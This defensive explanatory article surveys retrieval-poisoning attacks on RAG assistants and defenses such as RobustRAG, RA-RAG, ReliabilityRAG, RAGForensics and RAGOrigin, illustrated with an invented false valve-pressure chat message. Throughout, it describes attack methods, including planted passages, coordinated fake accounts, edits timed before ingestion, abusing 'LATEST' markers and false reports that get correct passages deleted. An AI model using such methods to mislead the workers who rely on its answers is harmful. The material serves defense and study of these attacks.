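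The usual safeguard is a human analyst, but analysts read many of the same public sources as the machines. If somebody has altered a Wikipedia article, an analyst who checks an answer against it may find the same false statement. Some outputs are hard to check. Hershkovitz gives the example of a program that classifies objects in satellite images, which could make errors for months because nobody can check on the ground. Even a suspicion of poisoning can do harm by making commanders slow down or abandon a tool that works.

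The memorandum is more convincing on exposure to such attacks than on how often they happen. Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a pro-Russian network of websites, and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin. None is an attack on a military system, and most of the memorandum concerns training data. But its practical aim is for an agency to know where information came from, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves, and that applies equally to retrieval. The US Air Force has not settled how to do this. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* lists as an open research question how to verify that models used for intelligence meet standards such as traceability to sources.

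### RobustRAG: one answer per passage

In the Admiralty system, a report gets the top number, 1, when other sources agree with it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence, RobustRAG, that relies on agreement alone and ignores who wrote each passage. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, rather than from one prompt containing them all, so a planted passage can affect only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then drops the "I don't know" replies and combines the rest.

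For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "10 bar" and "the limit is 10 bar" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in at least μ answers:

μ = min(0.2n, 3)

Here, n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and 0.2 and 3 are the settings for short answers. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. Another version adds up the model's predictions for the next word across all passages and picks the word with the highest total.

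The guarantee is easiest to see in the vote. If six honest passages support 10 bar and two support another figure, 10 bar leads by four votes, so an attacker who adds three false votes cannot change the winner, whatever the messages contain. Xiang and colleagues extended this reasoning to free text by working out every answer an attacker could cause. A question counts as certified if all of those answers are correct. The table shows results when an attacker controls one of ten passages.

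| Test and model | Way of combining | Correct without attack, ordinary RAG | Correct without attack, RobustRAG | Guaranteed correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral 7B | Keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, Mistral 7B | Next word | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | Next word | 57% | 53% | 36% |

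The guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only a minority of free-text questions. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, which a test against known attacks cannot show. However, calculating the guarantee's coverage requires the right answer and a set of clean passages, so a technician cannot find out whether it covers his own question.

RobustRAG may still withstand an attack on questions its guarantee doesn't cover. When Xiang and colleagues planted a false passage in the RealtimeQA test with Mistral, the attacker's answer appeared 80% of the time with ordinary RAG and 15% of the time with RobustRAG's keyword method.

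All this depends on useful, genuine passages outnumbering the planted ones. Irrelevant passages don't help because they produce no answer. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guaranteed share fell to zero.

In the original tests, accuracy on short questions fell by at most seven points, and answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Longer answers lost more quality, with the score for biographies written with Mistral falling from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) later found mostly larger losses with the keyword method. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 77% to 71% on RealtimeQA and from 66.6% to 60.4% on Natural Questions, and the biography score fell from 81 to 61.2. Three of RobustRAG's developers also worked on that paper, so these figures do not come from a rival team.

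The keyword rule has a weakness that matters for chat. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, μ is at most 1, so a keyword found in only one answer is kept. Suppose only the manual and the false message answer the question about V-204. Both "10 bar" and "16 bar" are kept, and the model has to choose between them without seeing the passages or the counts.

### Attacks on RobustRAG in 2026

A single planted document can sometimes defeat a defence that follows RobustRAG's design. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested such a defence against MONOLOGUE, a newer attack that plants one document per question. The attack succeeded on 43% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS MARCO. A version of the older CorruptRAG attack reached 48%, 34% and 29%. The defence lowered MONOLOGUE's success on every collection, but the researchers reused documents prepared for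 the undefended system, so an attacker who tailored documents to the defence might do better.

These results are consistent with the guarantee, which never covered most free-text questions, but they suggest that the original figure of 15% depended on the attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a review of 21 evaluations of defences, notes that RobustRAG's false passages came from GPT-4, followed PoisonedRAG's pattern and repeated their text five to ten times. Several later defences were also tested on PoisonedRAG's passages or close copies of them. Good scores across these papers may therefore partly reflect one style of attack.

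*PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another way of combining passages, with a proven limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the result. It also points out that a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. Attack success rates therefore need to be read alongside the share of correct answers, which *Logic Hijacking of RAG* does not report for this defence.

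### A vote about V-204

A plain vote gives the manual and a stranger's message one vote each. The natural improvement is to give each source a weight that depends on p, the probability that it is right:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from the rules of probability. Suppose the limit is either 10 or 16 bar, equally likely at the start, and each source errs independently of the others. A source that is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to say "10 bar" when the limit is 10 as when it is 16. To combine several sources, we multiply their ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights.

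In an invented example, the manual has a p of 0.95 and so a weight of log(19), or 2.94, while a chat account has a p of 0.6 and a weight of log(1.5), or 0.41. The table shows what happens as more accounts claim 16 bar when the manual gives 10 bar.

| False messages | Plain vote | Total weight for 16 bar | Weight for 10 bar | Weighted vote | Probability that 10 bar is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
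| 1 | Tie | 0.41 | 2.94 | 10 bar | 93% |
| 3 | 16 bar | 1.22 | 2.94 | 10 bar | 85% |
| 7 | 16 bar | 2.84 | 2.94 | 10 bar | 53% |
| 8 | 16 bar | 3.24 | 2.94 | 16 bar | 43% |

Three false messages win the plain vote but lose the weighted one, and eight win both. The number needed to win the weighted vote depends heavily on the estimates of how often each source is right. If chat accounts were right 70% of the time, each would weigh 0.85 and four would be enough. If the manual were right 99% of the time, it would take twelve accounts that were each right 60% of the time. A plant that guessed these rates would therefore also be guessing how many accounts an attacker needed.

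### Estimating how reliable a source is

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate reliability without a person checking the facts. Its system, RA-RAG, treats each website or account as a source and tests each source with a set of questions.

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. For each question, the system takes a weighted vote and treats the winning answer as correct.
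3. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that matched the winners. "I don't know" does not count against it.
4. The system turns the reliabilities into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG searches each source separately, starting with the most reliable, and stops once four have given a relevant answer. This would address the original problem in the plant, where the manual ranked fourth and never reached the model. RA-RAG would search a manual with the best record first, even if many chat messages resembled the question more closely. With 1,000 sources, stopping early cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

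Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%, and each covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | Plain vote among sources | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
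| 4 | 45.8% | 45.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 20.1% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With one unreliable source, the weights made no useful difference. With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG still gave the right answer more than half the time, while RobustRAG did worse than the model with no sources (25.3%).

RA-RAG gives a source with estimated reliability w a weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, instead of the logarithmic weight used in the valve example. With only the manual and three chat accounts as sources, the manual would weigh 2.8 and each account 1.4, so the same false message from all three accounts would outweigh the manual by 4.2 to 2.8. The rule makes more sense when a question has many possible wrong answers, because independent sources then seldom make the same mistake and their agreement is stronger evidence than in a choice between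 two figures. It is still a poor fit for the valve example, where the manual deserves far more trust than the channel.

The researchers also tried the estimation step on real sources, using Google News to check claims by two politicians and posts from a breaking-news account on X. The estimates came close to the share of claims that fact-checkers judged true: 17.5% against 16.5% for one politician, 53.9% against 60.6% for the other, and 66.0% against 73.8% for the X account. The method was less accurate on individual claims from the X account, because fewer other sources had covered such recent events. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for the same reason. Newspapers don't cover V-204, so a plant would have to compare old chat messages with its maintenance records.

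### When the trust signal is search rank

ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues' system, combines agreement between documents with their existing ranking, which it uses as a signal of trust. The main model first answers from each document separately, as in RobustRAG. A smaller model then marks each pair of answers that contradict each other, and the system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full, so it loses less detail than when it works from keywords.

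The ReliabilityRAG paper proves that the chance of choosing a bad document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are bad and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents from Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG answered 66.0% of questions correctly without an attack, nearly matching ordinary RAG's 66.6%. When the top document contained a planted instruction, it answered 59.6% correctly, compared with 31.2% for ordinary RAG and 57.6% for RobustRAG. Its lead over RobustRAG was much larger on biographies (77.9 points to 60.4).

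A version for 50 documents draws 20 random samples of two documents each, and each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The top document is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last, which has about a 2% chance of appearing in any sample. This explains why an attack on the last document left accuracy unchanged at 68.6%, while an attack on the top one reduced it to 60.8%.

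Shen and colleagues designed the system for web search, where a high rank is hard to obtain because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. In a workplace index, rank usually measures only similarity to the question. If the invented plant's index returned four passages, the unanswered question and the complaint about the gauge would produce "I don't know" and be dropped. The false message, ranked second, and the manual, ranked fourth, would remain, with no other passage supporting either. ReliabilityRAG would choose the false message because it ranks higher, and answer 16 bar.

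The plant would have to rank passages by trust as well as similarity. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes one such method, RAGRank, which adds a score for the source's authority during retrieval. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), RAGRank calculates authority from links between documents. Chat messages seldom link to one another, so the plant would probably have to assign the scores itself.

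### Copied messages and coordinated accounts

Adding the weights is valid only if the sources err independently. If one person posts "16 bar" and seven colleagues repeat it without looking at the valve, the weighted vote adds 0.41 eight times and reaches 3.24, although only one person made a judgement. If the limit is really 10 bar, the chance that eight independent accounts are all wrong is 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand. If seven of them copy the first, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.4. The eight messages together should therefore weigh 0.41, which puts the probability of 10 bar at 93% instead of 43%.

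Eight accounts run by one attacker present the same problem, and using 0.41 for them may be too generous, since that figure describes ordinary colleagues. Honest people can also share an error, for example if three technicians read the same misprinted label. A colleague who looks up the manual's limit and posts it in the channel likewise adds no new evidence for 10 bar.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* lists coordinated corroboration as a known way to defeat defences that combine passages. Web pages can also agree without coordination because they copy the same text. Hershkovitz describes how blogs and other wikis mirror Wikipedia, and how automated collection then treats the repetition as confirmation. Intelligence analysts face the same danger when two reports come from one informant, so a grade of 1 is supposed to require independent sources.

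RA-RAG's test design ruled out coordination among unreliable sources. Each one picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so two false answers to the same question matched only about one time in nine. The honest sources agreed with one another, so the system could find the truth even with seven bad sources out of nine. If five of nine accounts instead coordinated to give the same false answer to each test question, and the other four were always right, the five would win every vote. RA-RAG would then estimate the attacker's reliability at 100% and the honest accounts' at 0%. Its formula would give each attacking account a weight of 8 and each honest one a weight of −1.

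An attacker with fewer accounts could answer truthfully for months and then lie once. Hwang and colleagues recognise a similar risk from hacked accounts, which keep their high weights until the next update.

The plant could count a message and its quotations as one source. This is easy when the chat service marks quotations, but reworded copies would still count separately. The plant could also limit the total weight of all chat accounts to, say, 2, so that no number of messages could outweigh the manual. This limit doesn't require anyone to detect copying, but it would prevent the assistant from accepting a real change that the whole maintenance team had reported.

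### One correct message from an unknown author

Suppose a contractor nobody in the plant knows, rather than an inspector, finds the crack in V-204 and posts, "Body cracked, keep below 6 bar." He is right, but no one else has seen the crack. The manual and two older messages still give 10 bar.

Every method described here would probably discard the contractor's warning. RobustRAG is not designed to protect an answer that has fewer supporting passages than the false one, and Xiang and colleagues do not rely on dates because an attacker can forge them. ReliabilityRAG would choose the three passages that agree, so its final model would never receive the message. RA-RAG could not calculate a reliability for the contractor if he had answered none of its test questions, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

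If the plant gave him a p of 0.6 anyway, his weight of 0.41 would be far smaller than the manual's 2.94. Even without the two older messages, the probability of 6 bar would be only about 7%. That is probably too low, because the manual's 95% measures how often its figures are right in normal use and doesn't account for damage since the last revision.

But a 7% chance of a cracked valve is a good reason to lower the pressure. If a burst would cost 100 times as much as running the valve at low pressure until somebody inspects it, lowering the pressure is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crack is above 1%. Choosing between reports by vote hides that chance because only the winning claim is shown. An intelligence analyst would pass the message on with its source rated F, and a commander could decide what to do. An assistant could likewise show the warning beside the approved limit, as with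 any other unconfirmed message that lowers a limit.

A message from him that raised the limit would still have to wait for confirmation. The quickest way to confirm it would be to ask him, if the system had kept his name.

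## Provenance records and tracing a false answer to its message

The contractor's name is part of the message's provenance, which is the record of who wrote it, where and when, and what happened to it afterwards. If the message leads to a false answer, an investigator can use this record to find other messages from the same account and any copies the system has made.

### What to record about a message

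The table gives a provenance record for the false message about V-204, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Account 3187, display name "R. Hale" | Question the author or find the account's other messages |
| Account type | Guest (contractor) | Distinguish staff, guests and automated accounts |
| Channel | Maintenance, open to 140 staff and 12 guests | See who could have posted or corrected the message |
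| Time posted | 4 March 2026, 15:42 | Compare the message with revisions of the manual |
| Edits | 15:44, added "now" | Recover the wording at any given time |
| Deletion | Not deleted when last checked, 25 March, 02:10 | Remove the passage if the original disappears |
| Processing | Copied 4 March, 23:30; emoji removed; stored as passage 88121; used in the channel summary of 5 March | Find copies and processing errors |
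| Original | Web address of the message | Read the message in context |

The account number matters more than the display name, which users can often change. The system should take these fields from the chat service and never from the message text, where they can be forged, as in Ask Astro.

An attacker could post "16 bar" before the nightly ingestion and change it to "10 bar" the next morning. Without the edit history, the channel would show only the correct figure, while the assistant would still have the false one.

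An organisation that removes names for privacy can keep the full record in a separate store that only investigators can open. The passage then needs only a record number and a label such as "guest account, maintenance channel, 4 March 2026", which helps the model and the reader judge the message without naming anyone.

### Hashes and signatures

A record is of little use if somebody can secretly change it. A program can detect changes by storing a hash, a short code computed from the whole text. If the program later recomputes the hash and gets a different code, the text has changed.

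The method of computing the code determines which changes it can reveal. Suppose a program added up the standard number for each character, which is 48 for "0", 49 for "1" and 54 for "6". Changing 16 bar to 10 bar would lower the total by 6 and reveal the edit, but changing it to 61 bar would leave the total the same. A cryptographic hash avoids this weakness because, in practice, nobody can find a second text with the same code.

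Removing an emoji from a message changes its hash, just as changing the pressure figure does, so the record needs one hash for the original message and another for the cleaned passage.

An intruder who can alter the text may also be able to replace its hash. One protection is an append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. In a common design, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

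h_n = H(record_n, h_(n−1))

Here H is the hash function and h_n is the hash of entry n. Changing an old record would change every later hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere could detect the change.

A digital signature ties a text to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the text's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the text has changed or somebody signed it with a different key.

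People do not usually sign their chat messages digitally, so at the plant the ingestion program would probably have to sign them. Its signature would show that the program had collected this exact text. Attributing the text to R. Hale would still depend on the chat service's login.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data used both to train and to operate AI systems, but much of the detail is about training, and none of its ten general practices mentions retrieval.

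| Recommendation | Data it covers | Relevance to a chat knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Track where data came from and log its path through the system | Data for training and operation | Direct |
| Keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes | Data for training and operation | Direct |
| Use hashes to detect changes in storage or transmission | AI data in general | Direct |
| Sign original data and have whoever revises it sign the revision | Data for training and other steps that change the model | By analogy |
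| Remove suspicious or inaccurate data | Mainly training data | By analogy |
| Vary the order of snapshots, or freeze edits for review first | Large public collections such as Wikipedia | By analogy |

The agencies also advise using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". Applied strictly, that would exclude most chat.

Of the advice written for other kinds of data, the part on snapshots is the most useful. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a copy is made and rely on editors being too slow to remove it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A nightly ingestion program has the same weakness, and the deletion attack on Ask Astro would have exploited it. The plant could wait a day or two before indexing a message to give colleagues time to object.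 This would delay urgent warnings, and it would work only if somebody recognised the false message, a limitation the agencies acknowledge for snapshots.

None of this is legally required. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance. The guidance itself cites an executive order that binds US government bodies, but the passage it quotes from the order is about ideological bias.

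Legal duties to keep or delete messages, such as those in privacy law or a contract, may conflict with the advice. For example, a ledger containing the full text of messages could breach Slack's 2025 limits on storing them. A ledger of message numbers and hashes might avoid the problem, but a hash doesn't fully conceal a short message. Someone who guessed the wording about V-204 could try every pressure from 1 to 100 bar until the hash matched.

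In October, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published advice on AI supply chains that discusses training data and refers readers to the earlier joint data security guidance for more information. Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* reports that the advice recommends checking data with digital signatures or checksums.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the closest to a successor from 2026. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is also advice, on AI agents. It lists external data sources and memory among an agent's components, so it applies more closely to a workplace assistant than guidance on training data does.

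### RAGForensics: judging one passage at a time

A provenance record helps only after somebody has found the message. If the system logs which passages it gave the model for each answer, an investigator can start with that list. Otherwise, the investigator has to work back from the false answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method for tracing a false answer to its source. The process starts when a user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.

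1. The system's own retriever returns the k passages closest to the question, usually five.
2. A language model reads each passage with the question and the wrong answer. It judges whether the passage tries to induce that answer, without considering whether the answer is true.
3. The program sets aside every passage that the model flags and searches again without them.
4. It repeats these steps until it has k passages that the model has cleared.

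In the plant example, the model should flag the false message but not the complaint about the gauge. It would presumably also flag a supervisor's honest but outdated message, because that message supports 16 bar too. A flag is therefore evidence that a passage caused the answer, not that its author meant harm.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three public collections against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack using planted instructions, collecting 50 wrong answers for each combination. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest passages it examined and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. They then tested it against an attacker who knew the method and added to the planted passages either the right answer or a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the right answer. Even then, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted passages.

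After the flagged passages were removed, the system gave the attacker's answer in at most 12% of cases, but it answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. An assistant may therefore stop giving the false figure of 16 bar and still not give the correct figure of 10 bar.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added a passage containing the right answer between two "LATEST" markers, and told the model to give marked passages priority. The share of correct answers rose to between 96% and 100%. The fix requires somebody to know the right answer first. In chat, it could also create a new weakness, because an attacker who learned the marker could type it around "16 bar", and the model would then have an instruction to prefer the false message. To prevent this, the ingestion program would have to strip the marker from every incoming message.

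### RAGOrigin: scoring passages together

In September 2025, largely the same team reported a serious gap in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it on attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. The table compares RAGForensics with their new method, RAGOrigin, on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Planted passages missed by RAGForensics | Attack success after RAGForensics removal | Planted passages missed by RAGOrigin | Attack success after RAGOrigin removal |
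|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (false answer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming (refusal) | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| BadRAG (refusal) | 79% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom (refusal) | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison (refusal) | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the failures to instructions in the planted passages, which misled the judging model. RAGOrigin instead combines several scores.

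1. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of k.
2. It gives the groups to the assistant's model one at a time, and another model checks whether each answer matches the reported wrong one. It stops when half of the groups tested have not produced the wrong answer, and keeps all the passages tested so far as suspects.
3. It gives each suspect three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question after reading it, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer.
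4. It puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean of the three is the passage's responsibility score.
5. A clustering program divides the suspects into two groups by this score, and the higher group counts as poisoned.

In the plant, k is 3. The first three passages produce the answer 16 bar, and the next three, which include the manual, produce 10 bar. RAGOrigin therefore stops with six suspect passages. The scores below are invented but follow RAGOrigin's formula.

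| Passage | Similarity | Predicts the question | Predicts "16 bar" | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max pressure for V-204 is 16 bar now." | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| "Anyone know the max pressure for V-204?" | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| "V-204 pressure gauge is stuck again" | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Manual section on V-204 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| "V-204 gasket is on order" | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
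| "V-204 inspected in May" | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The widest gap is between 0.9 and −0.2, so the clustering program would flag both the false message and the colleague's innocent question. Losing the question would do little harm. But RAGOrigin would also flag an honest message with similar scores, such as "Max pressure for V-204 is 10 bar", because two of its three scores measure closeness to the question. FilterRAG has a similar problem with short, direct answers.

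The published tests of RAGOrigin covered seven collections and 15 attacks. In the main comparison, it wrongly flagged no more than 3% of honest passages and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. However, the main tests used five planted passages per question, whereas a chat channel may contain one planted message among several honest ones with nearly the same wording.

Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

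Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat RAGOrigin by adding honest text, a second false claim or specially chosen characters to the planted passages. On Natural Questions, the method still found practically all of them and wrongly flagged at most 4% of honest passages. Another attack used two passages that misled the model only when it read both, and at most 2% of those passages escaped detection. These results are strong, but the attacks came from the method's own designers, and other researchers may find better ones.

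The method's main weakness is that it relies on honest reports. An attacker could report the correct answer, 10 bar, as wrong, and RAGOrigin would then search for the passages that support it. If the plant removed flagged passages automatically, the attacker could get correct information deleted without posting anything. The researchers recommend having a person check flagged passages before they are removed. For V-204, that person should compare them with the manual.

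Some wrong answers come from the model itself. The RAGOrigin paper tests for these by running the question through the model without any passages and checking for the same mistake, which correctly identified 97% of such cases. RAGForensics instead removes the flagged passages and reruns the question. Neither method can trace an attack that produces random wrong answers instead of a particular one, and RAGOrigin does not yet handle conversations in which an answer depends on earlier messages.

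Both methods also work only if somebody notices the error. The technician does not know the limit, so he or she has no reason to report 16 bar as wrong. Staff could find some errors sooner by regularly asking the assistant for the plant's most important limits and comparing the answers with the manual.

### Removing the message and its copies

The agencies' section on deletion explains how to erase storage drives before reuse, which does not help with a single message in an index that staff are still using. A reasonable order for the plant would be:

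1. Block the passage from retrieval immediately.
2. Warn everyone who received the false answer, since somebody may already have run the valve at 16 bar. The plant can find these people only if it logged which passages went into each answer.
3. Save the message, its record and the affected answers as evidence.
4. Delete the original or exclude it from ingestion, so that the next run doesn't bring it back.
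5. Check the account's other messages and look for the same claim from other accounts.
6. Correct or delete the copies.
7. Ask the question again in several wordings, and inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

The copies are easy to overlook because each has its own text and may be in a different store.

| Copy | Why it may survive | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Channel summary | It is a separate passage with its own embedding | Generate it again without the false message |
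| Knowledge graph | The link between V-204 and 16 bar remains | Delete the link unless another valid source supports it |
| Cached answer | The system reuses it without searching again | Clear every saved answer that used the passage |
| Assistant's memory | The note is in another store | Correct or delete the note |
| Quotations and the assistant's own posts | They are new messages with other authors | Search for the valve and the figure together |
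| Backup | Restoring it brings the passage back | Keep a list of removed passages and apply it after restoring |

If the record of each copy lists the texts it came from, a program can follow the links from a false message to a summary of it, and from the summary to a note in the assistant's memory. The program will miss a copy that a colleague typed by hand. It may also find too much, because a summary of 200 messages is linked to the false one even if it leaves out the false claim. A person or another program still has to read the texts it finds to see which ones repeat the claim.

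An append-only ledger makes deletion harder, and the agencies accept that organisations may sometimes need to remove old material from one. If the ledger is separate from the search index, investigators can keep the evidence without the assistant retrieving it.

### A valid record of a false statement

Every field in the record for V-204 could be accurate even though the pressure limit is wrong. A matching hash shows only that the false sentence has not changed since the program stored it. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed details about the origin of an image or other file, provide context but cannot by themselves establish whether the content is true.

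The record of the supervisor's temporary limit would also remain accurate long after the limit had lapsed. The plant could add an expiry date field to such records, but the supervisor would have to remember to fill it in.

A message posted from a stolen account also has a valid record. If somebody posted with R. Hale's password, the chat service would record Hale's account, the hash would match and the ingestion program's signature would be valid. Investigators who looked only at the record would blame Hale, so they should also check the login history for an unfamiliar device or location.

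Even then, the plant can use the record to limit the damage. Once it knows when the theft happened, it can block every passage posted from account 3187 since then, including false ones that nobody has reported.
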